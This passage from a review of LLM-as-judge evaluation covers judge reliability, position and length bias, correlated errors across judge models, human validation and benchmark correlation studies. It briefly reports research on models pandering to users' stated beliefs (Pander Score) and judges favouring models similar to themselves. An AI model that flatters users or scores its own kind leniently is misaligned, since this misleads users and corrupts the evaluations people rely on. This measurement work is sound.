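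The study shows that a judge can be both reliable and biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability of any judge tested, 0.992, so it gave nearly the same verdicts every time it saw the same comparisons. It also had the strongest position bias, 0.192, which means it chose one position about 69 percent of the time when each pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. High reliability does not rule out position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly reliable. Most of the other judges had much weaker position bias, including Claude Opus 4.6 at only 0.004.

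Unlike earlier reports, Norman and colleagues found negligible length bias. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. They tested only one prompt template, with the models' reasoning switched off or limited, and they warn against generalising from the result. If people prefer the longer answer 70 percent of the time, a judge that agrees with them on 83 percent of comparisons, and whose disagreements are unrelated to length, would choose the longer answer about 63 percent of the time. Correlations this close to zero are therefore surprising, which is a reason to doubt the measure. They would also not prove a lack of bias, because a judge that ignored length could be undervaluing the detail that people like in longer answers.

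### Unstable verdicts and stable rankings

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions. They ran 25 judges on the latest version of JudgeSense, which contains 880 items with human labels. Each judge evaluated every item under two differently worded instructions for the same decision. It also evaluated each item twice under the same instruction, because a judge's verdicts can vary even when the prompt stays the same. The effect of rewording is the agreement between repeats minus the agreement between wordings.

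On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It lowered agreement by 6 points when they checked facts, 4.5 when they chose the preferred response and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant passage. Much of the difference comes from the number of possible ratings. When the team reduced the coherence ratings to high or low, agreement fell by only 7 points.

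Judges from the same developer tend to react alike, so the team treated each developer's models as one cluster in its statistical tests. This made the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger, and only the effects on coherence and fact-checking remained clearly above the team's threshold of 2 points. In an earlier version of the study, the team had used three judges from one developer and concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. With 25 judges, the differences between judges were about as large as those between tasks, so the team withdrew the claim.

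A small drop in agreement after rewording can also mean that a judge is too erratic for wording to matter. On coherence, one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself on 63.0 percent of identical prompts and 62.8 percent of reworded ones. In the first version of the benchmark, the correct answer always came first in pairwise questions. Most judges had perfect consistency scores, but a judge could have scored perfectly on both consistency and accuracy by always choosing the first answer. Even in the corrected version, a judge that makes the same mistake under both wordings gets full marks for consistency, by design.

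Judges can be very inconsistent when they have to make very fine distinctions. In a preregistered audit, *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) planned to test whether a model can tell from part of a worked solution whether the final answer will be right. They did not reach that test because the model's judgments failed the preliminary consistency checks. When the model assessed the same solutions again in the same session, the two rankings had a median Spearman coefficient of 0.40, below the required 0.90. In a second attempt, a model ranked ten candidates and received the identical request the next day, and agreement was 0.78, below the required 0.99.

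Repeats on the same day agreed just as poorly as repeats a day apart, and this happened with all four providers tested. One cause is that shared servers process requests in batches, and the composition of a batch can slightly change the calculation. The differences between candidates were also often far smaller than this noise, and the researchers accept that their task was close to a worst case. This explains how Norman and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.94 for judges that only had to choose between two answers.

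The audit also found a systematic error. The model had to answer A or B, and switching which letter meant "correct" changed the readings about as much as the real differences between solutions did. Zhu and Zhang cancelled most of this error by asking every question with both letter assignments, since repeating the original question would not have removed it.

Averaging many verdicts can make a ranking look precise even when the individual verdicts are hard to explain. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined Arena-Hard Auto, which ranks models by a judge's comparisons of their answers to 500 difficult questions. They had four judges grade the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. If the judges followed the rubric, the grades should largely determine the verdict. But the unexplained share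 of the variation in verdicts ranged from 26 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 90 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning.

The five criteria also produced almost the same ranking of models, with correlations above 0.93 between most pairs. When the team converted the comparisons into chess-style ratings, the criteria accounted for nearly all the variation in the overall ratings (*R*² = 0.998). Feuer and colleagues argue that this conversion hides real uncertainty. Averaging over hundreds of questions legitimately reduces noise, so a ranking isn't flawed just because it is stable while the individual verdicts are noisy. But averaging also keeps whatever the judge consistently favors, and criteria that correlate this strongly cannot show whether that is correctness or style. All four judges are now old models, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

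### Evidence that judges make the same errors

None of these results shows directly that different judges share a bias. To show that, researchers need to compare the judges' mistakes on answers known to be correct or incorrect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

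Using random choice as the baseline favors the hypothesis of a shared bias, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models, and because a mistake in the answer key would cause two correct models to be marked wrong on the same question. These explanations matter less for judging, since a judge that accepts a tempting wrong answer still inflates the score.

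Suppose a judge without reference answers answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and accepts only answers that match its own. A weaker model solves 60 of those 80 questions and fails all the others. On the 20 questions that the judge gets wrong, the model gives the same wrong answer as the judge 12 times, or 60 percent. The judge accepts 72 answers, so the model's score is 12 points too high. A stronger model solves the judge's 80 questions and 10 more. The judge rejects those 10 correct answers but accepts 6 of the model's 10 wrong ones, so the model scores 86 instead of 90. The measured gap between the models is 14 points instead of 30. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used each company's leading model as a judge. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

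In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The team also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure each one's accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to the judge's. Their measure of similarity has the same form as kappa, but uses the probabilities that models assign to each option and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

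Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Part of this is legitimate, because an accurate model resembles an accurate judge. But after they controlled for accuracy, similarity and score still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51 percent. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved.

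Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. For *k* judges with an average error correlation of *r*, the number of independent judges that would be worth as much is

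*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For this panel, the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding judges whose errors are similarly correlated could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. For the invented panel of five above, where two thirds of each judge's error variance is shared, the formula gives 1.4.

The panel of judges was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and its best member on 71.8 percent. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Kohli estimates that the rate would be about 0.02 percent if the judges were independent.

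With reworded instructions, the panel was equivalent to 2.17 independent judges, and with the order of the labels reversed, it was equivalent to 2.15. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94. The shared errors were therefore very robust to changes in the prompt, as a real ability would be.

Annotators often disagreed about these items and the majority isn't always right, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Shared difficulty also explains little of the correlation between the judges' errors, which fell to an average of 0.06 when Kohli shuffled the errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement.

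*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three newer language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. On seven sets of graded items, such as essays and chatbot replies, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On the essays, weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, averaged 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and human labels.

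The team also looked at the errors each decision model made most confidently. The language models repeated 96 percent of these errors for one decision model, Jev, compared with about 50 percent expected if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, they repeated 86.5 percent, compared with an expected 48 percent. More expensive language models from the same companies also repeated the errors.

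Some of the judges' shared disagreement with people may reflect a difference in standards. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three language models gave lower grades on average than people did, and Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the written rubric. Noise in the human labels would also lower the judges' agreement with them. Whatever the cause, replacing one of these judges with another would have left most of the disagreements with people unchanged.

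### A careful change of judges

Changing the judge is still useful if the authors are clear about what it tests. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026), for example, measures how far models adapt their claims to what a user seems to believe. The benchmark contains 349 statements and about 11,000 prompts that express different degrees of belief in them. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash estimate how strongly each prompt and each reply supports the statement. The Pander Score is the slope of the line relating the reply's support to the prompt's, multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's.

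The team rescored a sample of results for eight models with Claude Sonnet 5, a judge from a third company. No statistically significant difference between two models changed direction, so the ranking is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one judge or a judge's preference for its own company's models. However, when Claude Sonnet 5 did all the scoring, up to 5 of 20 significant differences on prompts that assign a task were no longer significant.

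The size of the scores depended more on the judge. When each original judge scored alone, GPT-5.4-mini gave every model a score 6 to 34 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash did on those prompts. The leading models' published scores ranged from 17 to 70, so a 34-point difference is large. Claims about which of two models panders more are therefore safer than claims about how much a model panders, such as that it moves a fifth as far as its users.

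Changing the judge cannot rule out an error that all three judges make. A shared error would be harmless if it overstated the support in every reply by the same amount on the team's log-odds scale, because the slope would not change. But if all three judges scored a friendly tone as agreement, friendly models could look more sycophantic than they are.

Botas and colleagues therefore also had the judges score replies against a statement and its opposite, and the two probabilities summed to within 0.029 of 1 on average. A judge that mistook friendliness for agreement with any statement would tend to produce sums above 1, so this check can expose some errors that changing the judge would not reveal. They also compared the judges' estimates of support with the human consensus, and found correlations of 0.77 for 147 replies and 0.83 for 114 prompts. These samples are large enough to show that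 the judges broadly track what people understand, but too small to detect a modest bias towards one model's style.

In the same paper, two judges checked whether each prompt introduced new evidence. They agreed on 98.4 percent of prompts, but kappa was only 0.28 because new evidence was rare and the judges could agree on nearly all prompts by almost always answering no.

### Ways to reduce shared bias

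When a question has a known answer, the most direct remedy is to give the judge a reference answer. In Hua and colleagues' study, a judge with reference answers agreed almost perfectly with human markers on four of six benchmarks. The judges that favoured similar models in Goel and colleagues' experiment had no references and had to rely on what they knew. A reference makes a judge much less dependent on its own knowledge, but it must be correct to help. Feuer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Krumdick and colleagues in which judges' performance depended on the quality of the reference. If a language model wrote the reference, it may contain the same mistakes the judge would have made without it. Advice and creative writing often have no single correct answer to use as a reference.

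Another common proposal is to use judges from unrelated families, but this helped little in Kohli's data. Judges from the same family had only slightly more similar errors than judges from different families, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. A panel with one judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.93 independent judges, and weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped. Panels still reduce noise and quirks specific to individual models, and Kohli cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of small, diverse judges did better than a single large one. Choosing judges whose errors differ in practice makes more sense, but it requires a set of items with trusted labels. If the average error correlation in Kohli's panel fell from 0.39 to 0.20, the nine judges would be equivalent to about 3.5 independent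 ones.

Benchmark authors can also hide features that should not affect the score. Showing each pair in both orders and combining the verdicts cancels a constant preference for one position. Neutral labels reduced the preference in Padolsey's tests but didn't remove it. Authors can strip out formatting or adjust the scores for length. These measures make the score less valid when the hidden feature is part of the construct, as layout may be if the benchmark measures clarity. Removing a model's name may fail to prevent self-preference, because models can recognise their own writing. And a judge that makes the same factual error as the model it grades will accept that error in any style.

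Human labels can correct the scores without changing the judge. People check a random sample of the judge's verdicts for each model, and researchers subtract the judge's average error from that model's score. Suppose a judge gives model A a score of 80 percent and model B a score of 76, each on 5,000 answers, and people check 200 answers from each. For A, the judge accepts 16 answers that people reject and rejects 4 that they accept, so it overrates A by 12 answers in 200, or 6 points. For B, it makes 10 errors in each direction, which cancel out. The corrected scores are 74 for A and 76 for B.

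The correction has to be separate for each model, because correcting both by the judge's average error would have left A ahead. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every pair of model and judge for this reason. Any error in the human labels carries over into the correction, which also adds sampling error. In the example, the corrected difference of 2 points has a standard error of about 3 points, so the labels cast doubt on A's lead but don't establish that B is better.

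Kohli, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2025 that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that needs 1,000 labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with one. This limit often applies to benchmarks of the newest models, because those models may be at least as capable as any available judge.

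## Checking scores against human judgement

When benchmark authors say that people checked their scores, they may mean one of three things. Raters may have compared an original prompt with its paraphrase and judged whether both set the same task. They may have marked models' answers under the benchmark's own instructions, so that the authors could compare these marks with a judge model's. Or they may have judged for themselves how well each model shows the capability, without the benchmark's instructions or scores.

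Checking paraphrases supports the claim that a robustness experiment changed only the wording. Checking verdicts supports Kane's scoring inference, because it shows whether the judge applies the marking instructions as a person would. Neither check tests the instructions. If the instructions for a helpfulness benchmark reward answers that cover many points, human raters who follow them will reward those answers too, and agreement will be high whether or not users find the answers helpful. Only human judgement made independently of the instructions provides direct evidence about the construct. The human checks by Hua, Botas, Wu and their respective colleagues covered only verdicts or labels.

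### Agreement on answers and on models

A judge can agree with people on nearly every answer and still rank the models wrongly. In this invented example, three models each answer 100 questions, and the table shows the number of each model's answers that people and two judges accept.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Same verdict as people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 76 | 72 | | |
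| First judge | 75 | 76 | 77 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Second judge | 80 | 76 | 72 | 70% | 0.18 |

The first judge makes only 14 errors in 300 verdicts, but it rejects five of A's good answers and accepts five of C's bad ones, which reverses the ranking. The second judge makes 90 errors, but its ranking is correct because the errors cancel out, with 15 in each direction for every model. It is still unreliable on any single answer. Real errors rarely cancel exactly, but the example shows why a high overall agreement rate cannot confirm a ranking. Researchers also need enough human verdicts on each model to check whether the judge's errors favour some models over others.

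### When markers disagree with one another

Human judgements are a poor standard if another group of people would have given different ones. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, compared five language models with human markers on physics coursework and exam questions. One part of the study used 55 scripts, each containing five short essays on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Five people with experience of the course marked every script out of 100.

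The markers barely agreed on which scripts were better. The rank correlation between two markers averaged 0.054. Differences between scripts accounted for only 3.5% of the variation in single marks (an intraclass correlation of 0.035).

The models marked the scripts under three conditions, and the team compared the average of the five models' marks with the average of the five people's.

| What the models received | Average error, in marks | Rank correlation with the human average |
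|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| The human markers' guidance | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| The guidance and five marked example scripts | 3.2 | 0.03 |

Two human markers differed by 6.8 marks on average, and with the examples the models came closer to the human average than the markers came to each other. The examples had mainly shown the models what range of marks to use, and they still couldn't rank the scripts as the markers did. The average difference alone would therefore make the models look like much better markers than they were.

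The models' error of 3.2 marks means little here, because a rough calculation shows that giving every script the overall mean of 66 would have produced a smaller error. The human marks had a standard deviation of 6.1. Two marks drawn at random from a normal distribution with that spread would differ by 6.9 on average, almost exactly as much as two markers differed on the same script. An average of five such marks has a standard deviation of only about 2.7, so a constant mark of 66 would have been a little over 2 marks from the human average.

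Yeadon and colleagues also had the models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions, on which three human markers agreed unanimously 77 percent of the time. The models' average error was 8 percent of the available marks when they had a correct solution to compare against, and 32 percent when the solution was deliberately false. Their rank correlation with the human marks fell only from 0.89 to 0.77. With the false solution, the models marked much too harshly but still ranked the answers fairly well.

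The essay result is weak evidence about whether models can mark essays, as the team itself points out. If single marks have a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* markers has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With five markers and *r* = 0.035, the reliability of the markers' average score is 0.15. Even a perfect judge of whatever the markers were all responding to would be expected to give scores that correlate with that average at only about √0.15, or 0.39. With 55 scripts, the 95 percent interval around each model's correlation extends about 0.25 in both directions. The team would have needed about 110 markers per script to raise the reliability to 0.8.

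Reliability can also be low because the scripts were similar in quality. Human marks in this study clustered between 65 and 70, and the same markers might have agreed much better if some of the scripts had been terrible. Likewise, raters who easily tell a weak model's answers from a strong one's may disagree about which of two leading models gave the better answer.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

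Raters sometimes disagree because the question allows more than one answer. In the physics study, one question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer counted only the weight of the water, while the printed solution also included the pressure of the air above it. All five models gave the answer full marks and the human markers gave it none. Yeadon and colleagues count this as an error by the models, but either mark is arguably defensible.

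*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) examines items for which a single rater may consider several ratings correct. Most validation studies force the rater to choose one, which discards information. Suppose 100 raters decide whether a comment is toxic, and 40 choose "yes" and 60 choose "no". Perhaps 40 think only "yes" is defensible and 60 think only "no" is. Or perhaps all 100 think both answers are defensible, and 60 happened to choose "no". A moderator who wants to remove any comment that most raters think could reasonably be called toxic should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, but the recorded votes are identical.

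The paper proves that forced choices are enough to recover which answers raters considered defensible only if the options cover every combination of defensible answers. A yes-or-no question therefore needs a "maybe" option, and raters must be told to use it when both answers are reasonable. Without it, people and judge models may resolve ambiguous cases differently. A judge model that labels ambiguous comments "toxic" will disagree with people who label them "not toxic", even if both treat the same comments as ambiguous. Another model may match people's choices more often but be wrong about which comments are ambiguous.

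The way agreement is measured can change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They found that choosing a judge by its agreement with forced choices could produce one that performed up to 31 percent worse than the judge selected by their own method, which compares all the ratings that people and judges consider reasonable. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxicity by the new method and the second worst by the usual one.

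However, the team did not collect these fuller ratings from people. They started from existing forced choices and varied the assumed rate at which a rater who chose one option would also have accepted the other, using the range they had measured in judge models. The experiments therefore show that large reversals are possible under plausible assumptions, but not how often real raters would produce them. Finding out need not take many new ratings, since about 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough in the simulations to correct most of the problem in a larger set of forced choices.

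### Experts and crowd workers

For some constructs, raters also need specialist knowledge. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared scores from model graders and non-experts with expert scores. Three administrative assistants graded 47 school essays, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded 48 answers to specialised biology questions. GPT-4.1, using a single rubric, came about as close to the expert scores as the non-experts did, and in some cases closer.

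This pilot had only three graders per task, but it points to a risk for benchmark authors who compare a judge with people who know less than it does. The people's mistakes may lower agreement, and misconceptions they share with the judge may raise it. Expertise doesn't guarantee a usable standard either, as the physics markers showed. Who counts as qualified also depends on the construct. A biologist should decide whether a protocol would work, but an ordinary user may be best placed to say whether an unrequested suggestion is welcome.

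*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on needs that a user has implied but not stated. In one conversation, a user finishes planning an event installation and mentions loading the car the next day. A good reply suggests packing in reverse order, so that the things needed first come out first. The benchmark has 198 synthetic conversations with 624 opportunities to do this, and GPT-5.4 marks each reply as a pass, a partial pass or a fail.

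To check the judge, the team sampled 60 replies, spread evenly across three kinds of situation and five models, and almost evenly across the judge's three verdicts. Seventeen crowd workers marked them with the same rubrics. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.69. For the 45 replies with at least three ratings, the workers' majority verdict matched the judge's 29 times (64 percent), differed by one step 13 times and was the opposite 3 times. Weighted kappa was 0.59, with a 95 percent interval from 0.34 to 0.79.

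Agreement of 64 percent is modest, and Harfi and colleagues list it among the benchmark's weak points. The margin of error is also large, at about 14 percentage points. They describe the 16 disagreements as balanced because 11 were lenient and 5 harsh, but so few cases can't establish that. A split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five if both directions were equally likely, but a real bias towards leniency could also produce it.

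The team excluded workers whose ratings agreed too little with the judge's, which could have inflated the measured agreement. They had set this rule in advance and it removed only one person, so the effect is probably small, but excluding people for disagreeing with the judge is circular. Attention checks or agreement with the other workers would have been a better test of whether someone was doing the task properly.

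The human study also had too few replies, only 12 from each model, to check the ranking. This matters because the size of one important gap depended on the judge. On replies written after the user has signalled that the task is complete, GPT-5.5 led the second-best model by 25.5 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge, 8.2 when Claude Opus 4.7 was, and 5.0 when Kimi K2.6 was. The human study is too small to show which of these leads is most accurate.

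A second experiment came closer to independent judgement. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote replies with and without the rubric in its instructions, and people preferred the versions written with it in 80 percent of the 144 comparisons in which they had a preference. This is evidence that the rubric describes something people want, which agreement with the judge could not show. However, the experiment compared two ways of instructing one model, so it doesn't test the ranking of models. Replies with an extra suggestion may also be longer, and some of the preference could be for length.

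### How much of a human label is surface form

Length is a recurring problem in the label sets that researchers use to validate judges. Chen and colleagues tested judges' sensitivity to changes in meaning and also audited five public label sets. They trained simple predictors on surface features of the answers, such as length, punctuation, formatting, hedging word counts and short character sequences. In four of the sets, the task is to predict which of two answers was labelled as better, so guessing would be right half the time.

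| Label set | Where the labels come from | Accuracy from surface features alone |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How the authors built each pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the authors built each pair | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How the authors built each pair | 54.7% |

The fifth set, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers and has no comparable figure, so the paper's headline range of 55 to 67 percent comes from the other four sets.

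According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench's designers limited the length of the preferred answers so that a judge could not succeed by favouring long ones. But in the published set, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7 percent of the time, so the limit reversed the length clue instead of removing it. RM-Bench, which by design pairs answers at three levels of style, left much less for the predictors to use.

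These figures don't show that a single superficial habit explains all the labels. In the only two cases where the team could test a predictor on a set it wasn't trained on, agreement beyond chance was low (0.16 and 0.11), so much of what the predictors learned was specific to one set. Short sequences of characters may also partly reflect an answer's content, which would make "surface" features look more powerful than they are.

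Even so, the MT-Bench result changes how to read a judge's agreement with people. Norman and colleagues' judges matched people 79 to 85 percent of the time, which is 29 to 35 points above chance. If their pairs are comparable with those in MT-Bench, a program that understands nothing could get about 17 of those points. The judges may not be using the same clues, such as length, because better answers are often longer and a judge that recognised quality would match many of the same votes. The overall match rate can't show whether a judge is recognising quality or using those clues.

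A judge's agreement with people can rise because the people make more mistakes. In an invented set of 100 pairs of answers, the longer answer is the better one in 70 pairs, and the judge always picks the longer answer. If people always choose the better answer, the judge agrees with them on 70 pairs. If people are also swayed by length, and choose the longer, worse answer in 10 of the other 30 pairs, the judge agrees with them on 80, even though its verdicts are the same.

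Treating human agreement as the final test is open to a serious objection, because people may favour long, confident answers for the same reasons that judge models do. Many judge models also learned from human preferences. A person and a judge model can therefore agree because they share a bias, just as two judge models can. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether length predicts the MT-Bench votes so well because voters like length or because longer answers tend to be better.

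Authors can partly separate the two explanations with labels they already have. In the example, the judge never agrees with a vote for the shorter answer, so reporting agreement separately for those pairs would expose the problem. Chen and colleagues also recommend reporting the judge's accuracy alongside that of the best surface-only predictor and an estimate of how well people agree among themselves. The gap between the predictor's accuracy and human agreement is the range in which a judge's accuracy can show that it recognises more than style.

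### A study that could test a benchmark

To check whether a benchmark that scores the quality of advice puts four models in the right order, researchers would sample answers from all four models and from every level of the judge's scores. Sampling by score ensures that rare verdicts appear, but the results then need weighting by how often the judge gives each score. If the judge passes 10 percent of answers, and people agree with 60 percent of its passes and 95 percent of its fails, agreement is 77.5 percent in a sample with equal numbers of passes and fails, but 91.5 percent over the whole benchmark.

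Raters should not know which model wrote an answer or what score the judge gave it, and researchers should shuffle the answers so that raters can't tell which ones came from the same model. Raters and the judge also need the same information. In the physics study's test on scientific plots, the models received the code and text that came before each plot, while the human markers worked from finished documents.

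The authors could use two groups of raters to distinguish a fault in the judge from a fault in the rubric. One group would mark the answers with the benchmark's rubric. The other would rate the same answers independently, using only a plain definition of good advice. If the judge's scores match the first group's but not the second's, the judge is applying the rubric faithfully and the rubric is probably missing something. Both groups should be able to mark more than one rating as reasonable.

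Several people should rate each answer, and researchers should report how well these raters agree before comparing their ratings with the automated judge's scores. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75, and the judge's expected correlation with that average is at most √0.75, or about 0.87. Researchers should then report the chance-corrected agreement between the judge and the raters on single answers, followed by the difference between human and judge scores for each model.

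Researchers should then sort the disagreements by type. When the models in the physics study had no solution to compare against, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero, and zero to 9 answers that people had given full marks. With the correct solution, the first number fell to 2 but the second rose to 12. Some of those 12 answers were right apart from rounding, such as 9.361 yards where the solution had 9.4. An overall agreement rate would have shown only the net improvement. Because the models were unanimous in all these cases, people who reviewed only the answers on which the models disagreed would have missed them.

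The number of answers depends on the claim. To estimate an agreement rate of about 80 percent to within 5 points, the authors need roughly 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or 246 answers. Confirming the order of two models takes more. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* between models that succeed at a rate of about *p*, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of answers per model is approximately

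7.84 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

With *p* = 0.75 and a difference of 10 points, this is about 290 answers per model. Four models with 300 answers each and three raters per answer require 3,600 ratings from each group, or 120 hours of work at two minutes a rating. Detecting a difference of 5 points requires four times as many ratings. Giving every model the same questions usually reduces these numbers, but a check on a few dozen answers can still reveal only gross faults in a judge.

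The authors can test the raters for bias as Chen and colleagues tested judges, by including answers with a known difference. They might add 40 pairs in which a short answer gives sound advice and a long, confident one contains a serious error. Raters who often prefer the long answer are a poor standard for sound advice, even if they agree with one another. It may help to use specialist raters, give raters more time and let them look things up. If the benchmark is meant to measure how much people like an answer, a preference for length may be part of the construct, and the authors should say so in the definition.

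## Comparing a benchmark with other benchmarks

Collecting enough human ratings is expensive, but scores on other benchmarks are often already available. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other. Their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. If every pair of benchmarks correlates equally strongly, there is little reason to think any of them measures mathematics in particular.

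Psychologists have convergent evidence for a test when it correlates strongly with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence when it correlates more weakly with measures of other constructs. Cronbach and Meehl imagined an anxiety test with both kinds of evidence, which correlated strongly with an existing anxiety scale and hardly at all with vocational aims.

### Traits and methods

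Two tests can also agree because they collect or score answers in the same way, which is called a method effect. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed detecting it by measuring every trait with every method and putting all the correlations in one matrix. The matrix below uses invented correlations for two traits, reasoning and harmlessness, and two methods, multiple choice and written answers scored by a judge model.

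| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Harmlessness, multiple choice | Reasoning, judge | Harmlessness, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 0.80 | | | |
| Harmlessness, multiple choice | 0.50 | 0.80 | | |
| Reasoning, judge | 0.30 | 0 | 0.80 | |
| Harmlessness, judge | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In this hypothetical example, the trait accounts for 30 percent of the variance in each score, the method for 50 percent and noise for 20 percent, all uncorrelated. Scores from repeating the same test correlate at 0.80. Scores for the same trait measured by different methods correlate at only 0.30, while scores for different traits measured by the same method correlate at 0.50. The scores therefore depend more on how well a model handles the format than on its reasoning or harmlessness.

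Smaller experiments would not show this. A rewording experiment would produce only the values of 0.80, which combine the effects of trait and method. A researcher with only the judge-scored tests would see a correlation of 0.50 and might conclude that models that reason better are less harmful.

Researchers first applied the matrix to the "personalities" of language models. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) gave models two established questionnaires. It required the two measures of each trait to correlate with each other more strongly than with the measures of other traits, by more than 0.40 on average. But a habit of answering questionnaires in a certain way could affect both measures. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) added a very different method, human ratings of how the models behaved in conversations.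 The models' descriptions of themselves did not match these ratings well. The study used human ratings as its main standard because judge models might share biases.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Nobody designed the existing benchmarks to measure every trait by every method, so they do not form a complete matrix. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to these benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 meant to measure capabilities and 39 meant to measure aspects of safety. They gave each benchmark one of 11 labels, such as reasoning, bias or refusal (declining harmful requests), based mainly on its authors' description or on an existing classification.

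The team dropped eight benchmarks before the analysis. On four, the best model scored little higher than the median model, so the ranking carried little information. The other four had scoring problems. On one of these, bAbI, the prompt required a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed a two-step route. Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52. The team found the four benchmarks with scoring problems by comparing its rankings with published ones, but only three models appeared in both sets of results, so the check could easily have missed similar problems in other benchmarks.

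For the remaining 48 benchmarks, the team calculated the Spearman correlation between every pair of model rankings. It repeated the main analyses separately for older and newer models.

| Result | All 53 models | Released before October 2024 | Released later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between benchmarks with the same label: capability minus safety | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Average correlation between capability benchmarks: same label minus different labels | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
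| Average correlation between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |

Correlations between safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias, refusal or safety detection, were frequently close to zero or negative. A developer who chose a different bias benchmark could therefore get a very different ranking of models.

Capability benchmarks agreed with one another much better, whether or not they had the same label. A reasoning benchmark ranked models about as similarly to a knowledge benchmark as to another reasoning benchmark. This comparison excludes summarisation, which was distinct from the other capabilities. The results provide convergent evidence but no discriminant evidence. They suggest that these benchmarks have something in common, but not that the reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning in particular.

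Desai and colleagues checked these results with individual answers. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the simplest version, a model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*)))

For each pair of benchmarks, the team tried to predict whether held-out answers were correct, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, using separate abilities should barely improve the predictions.

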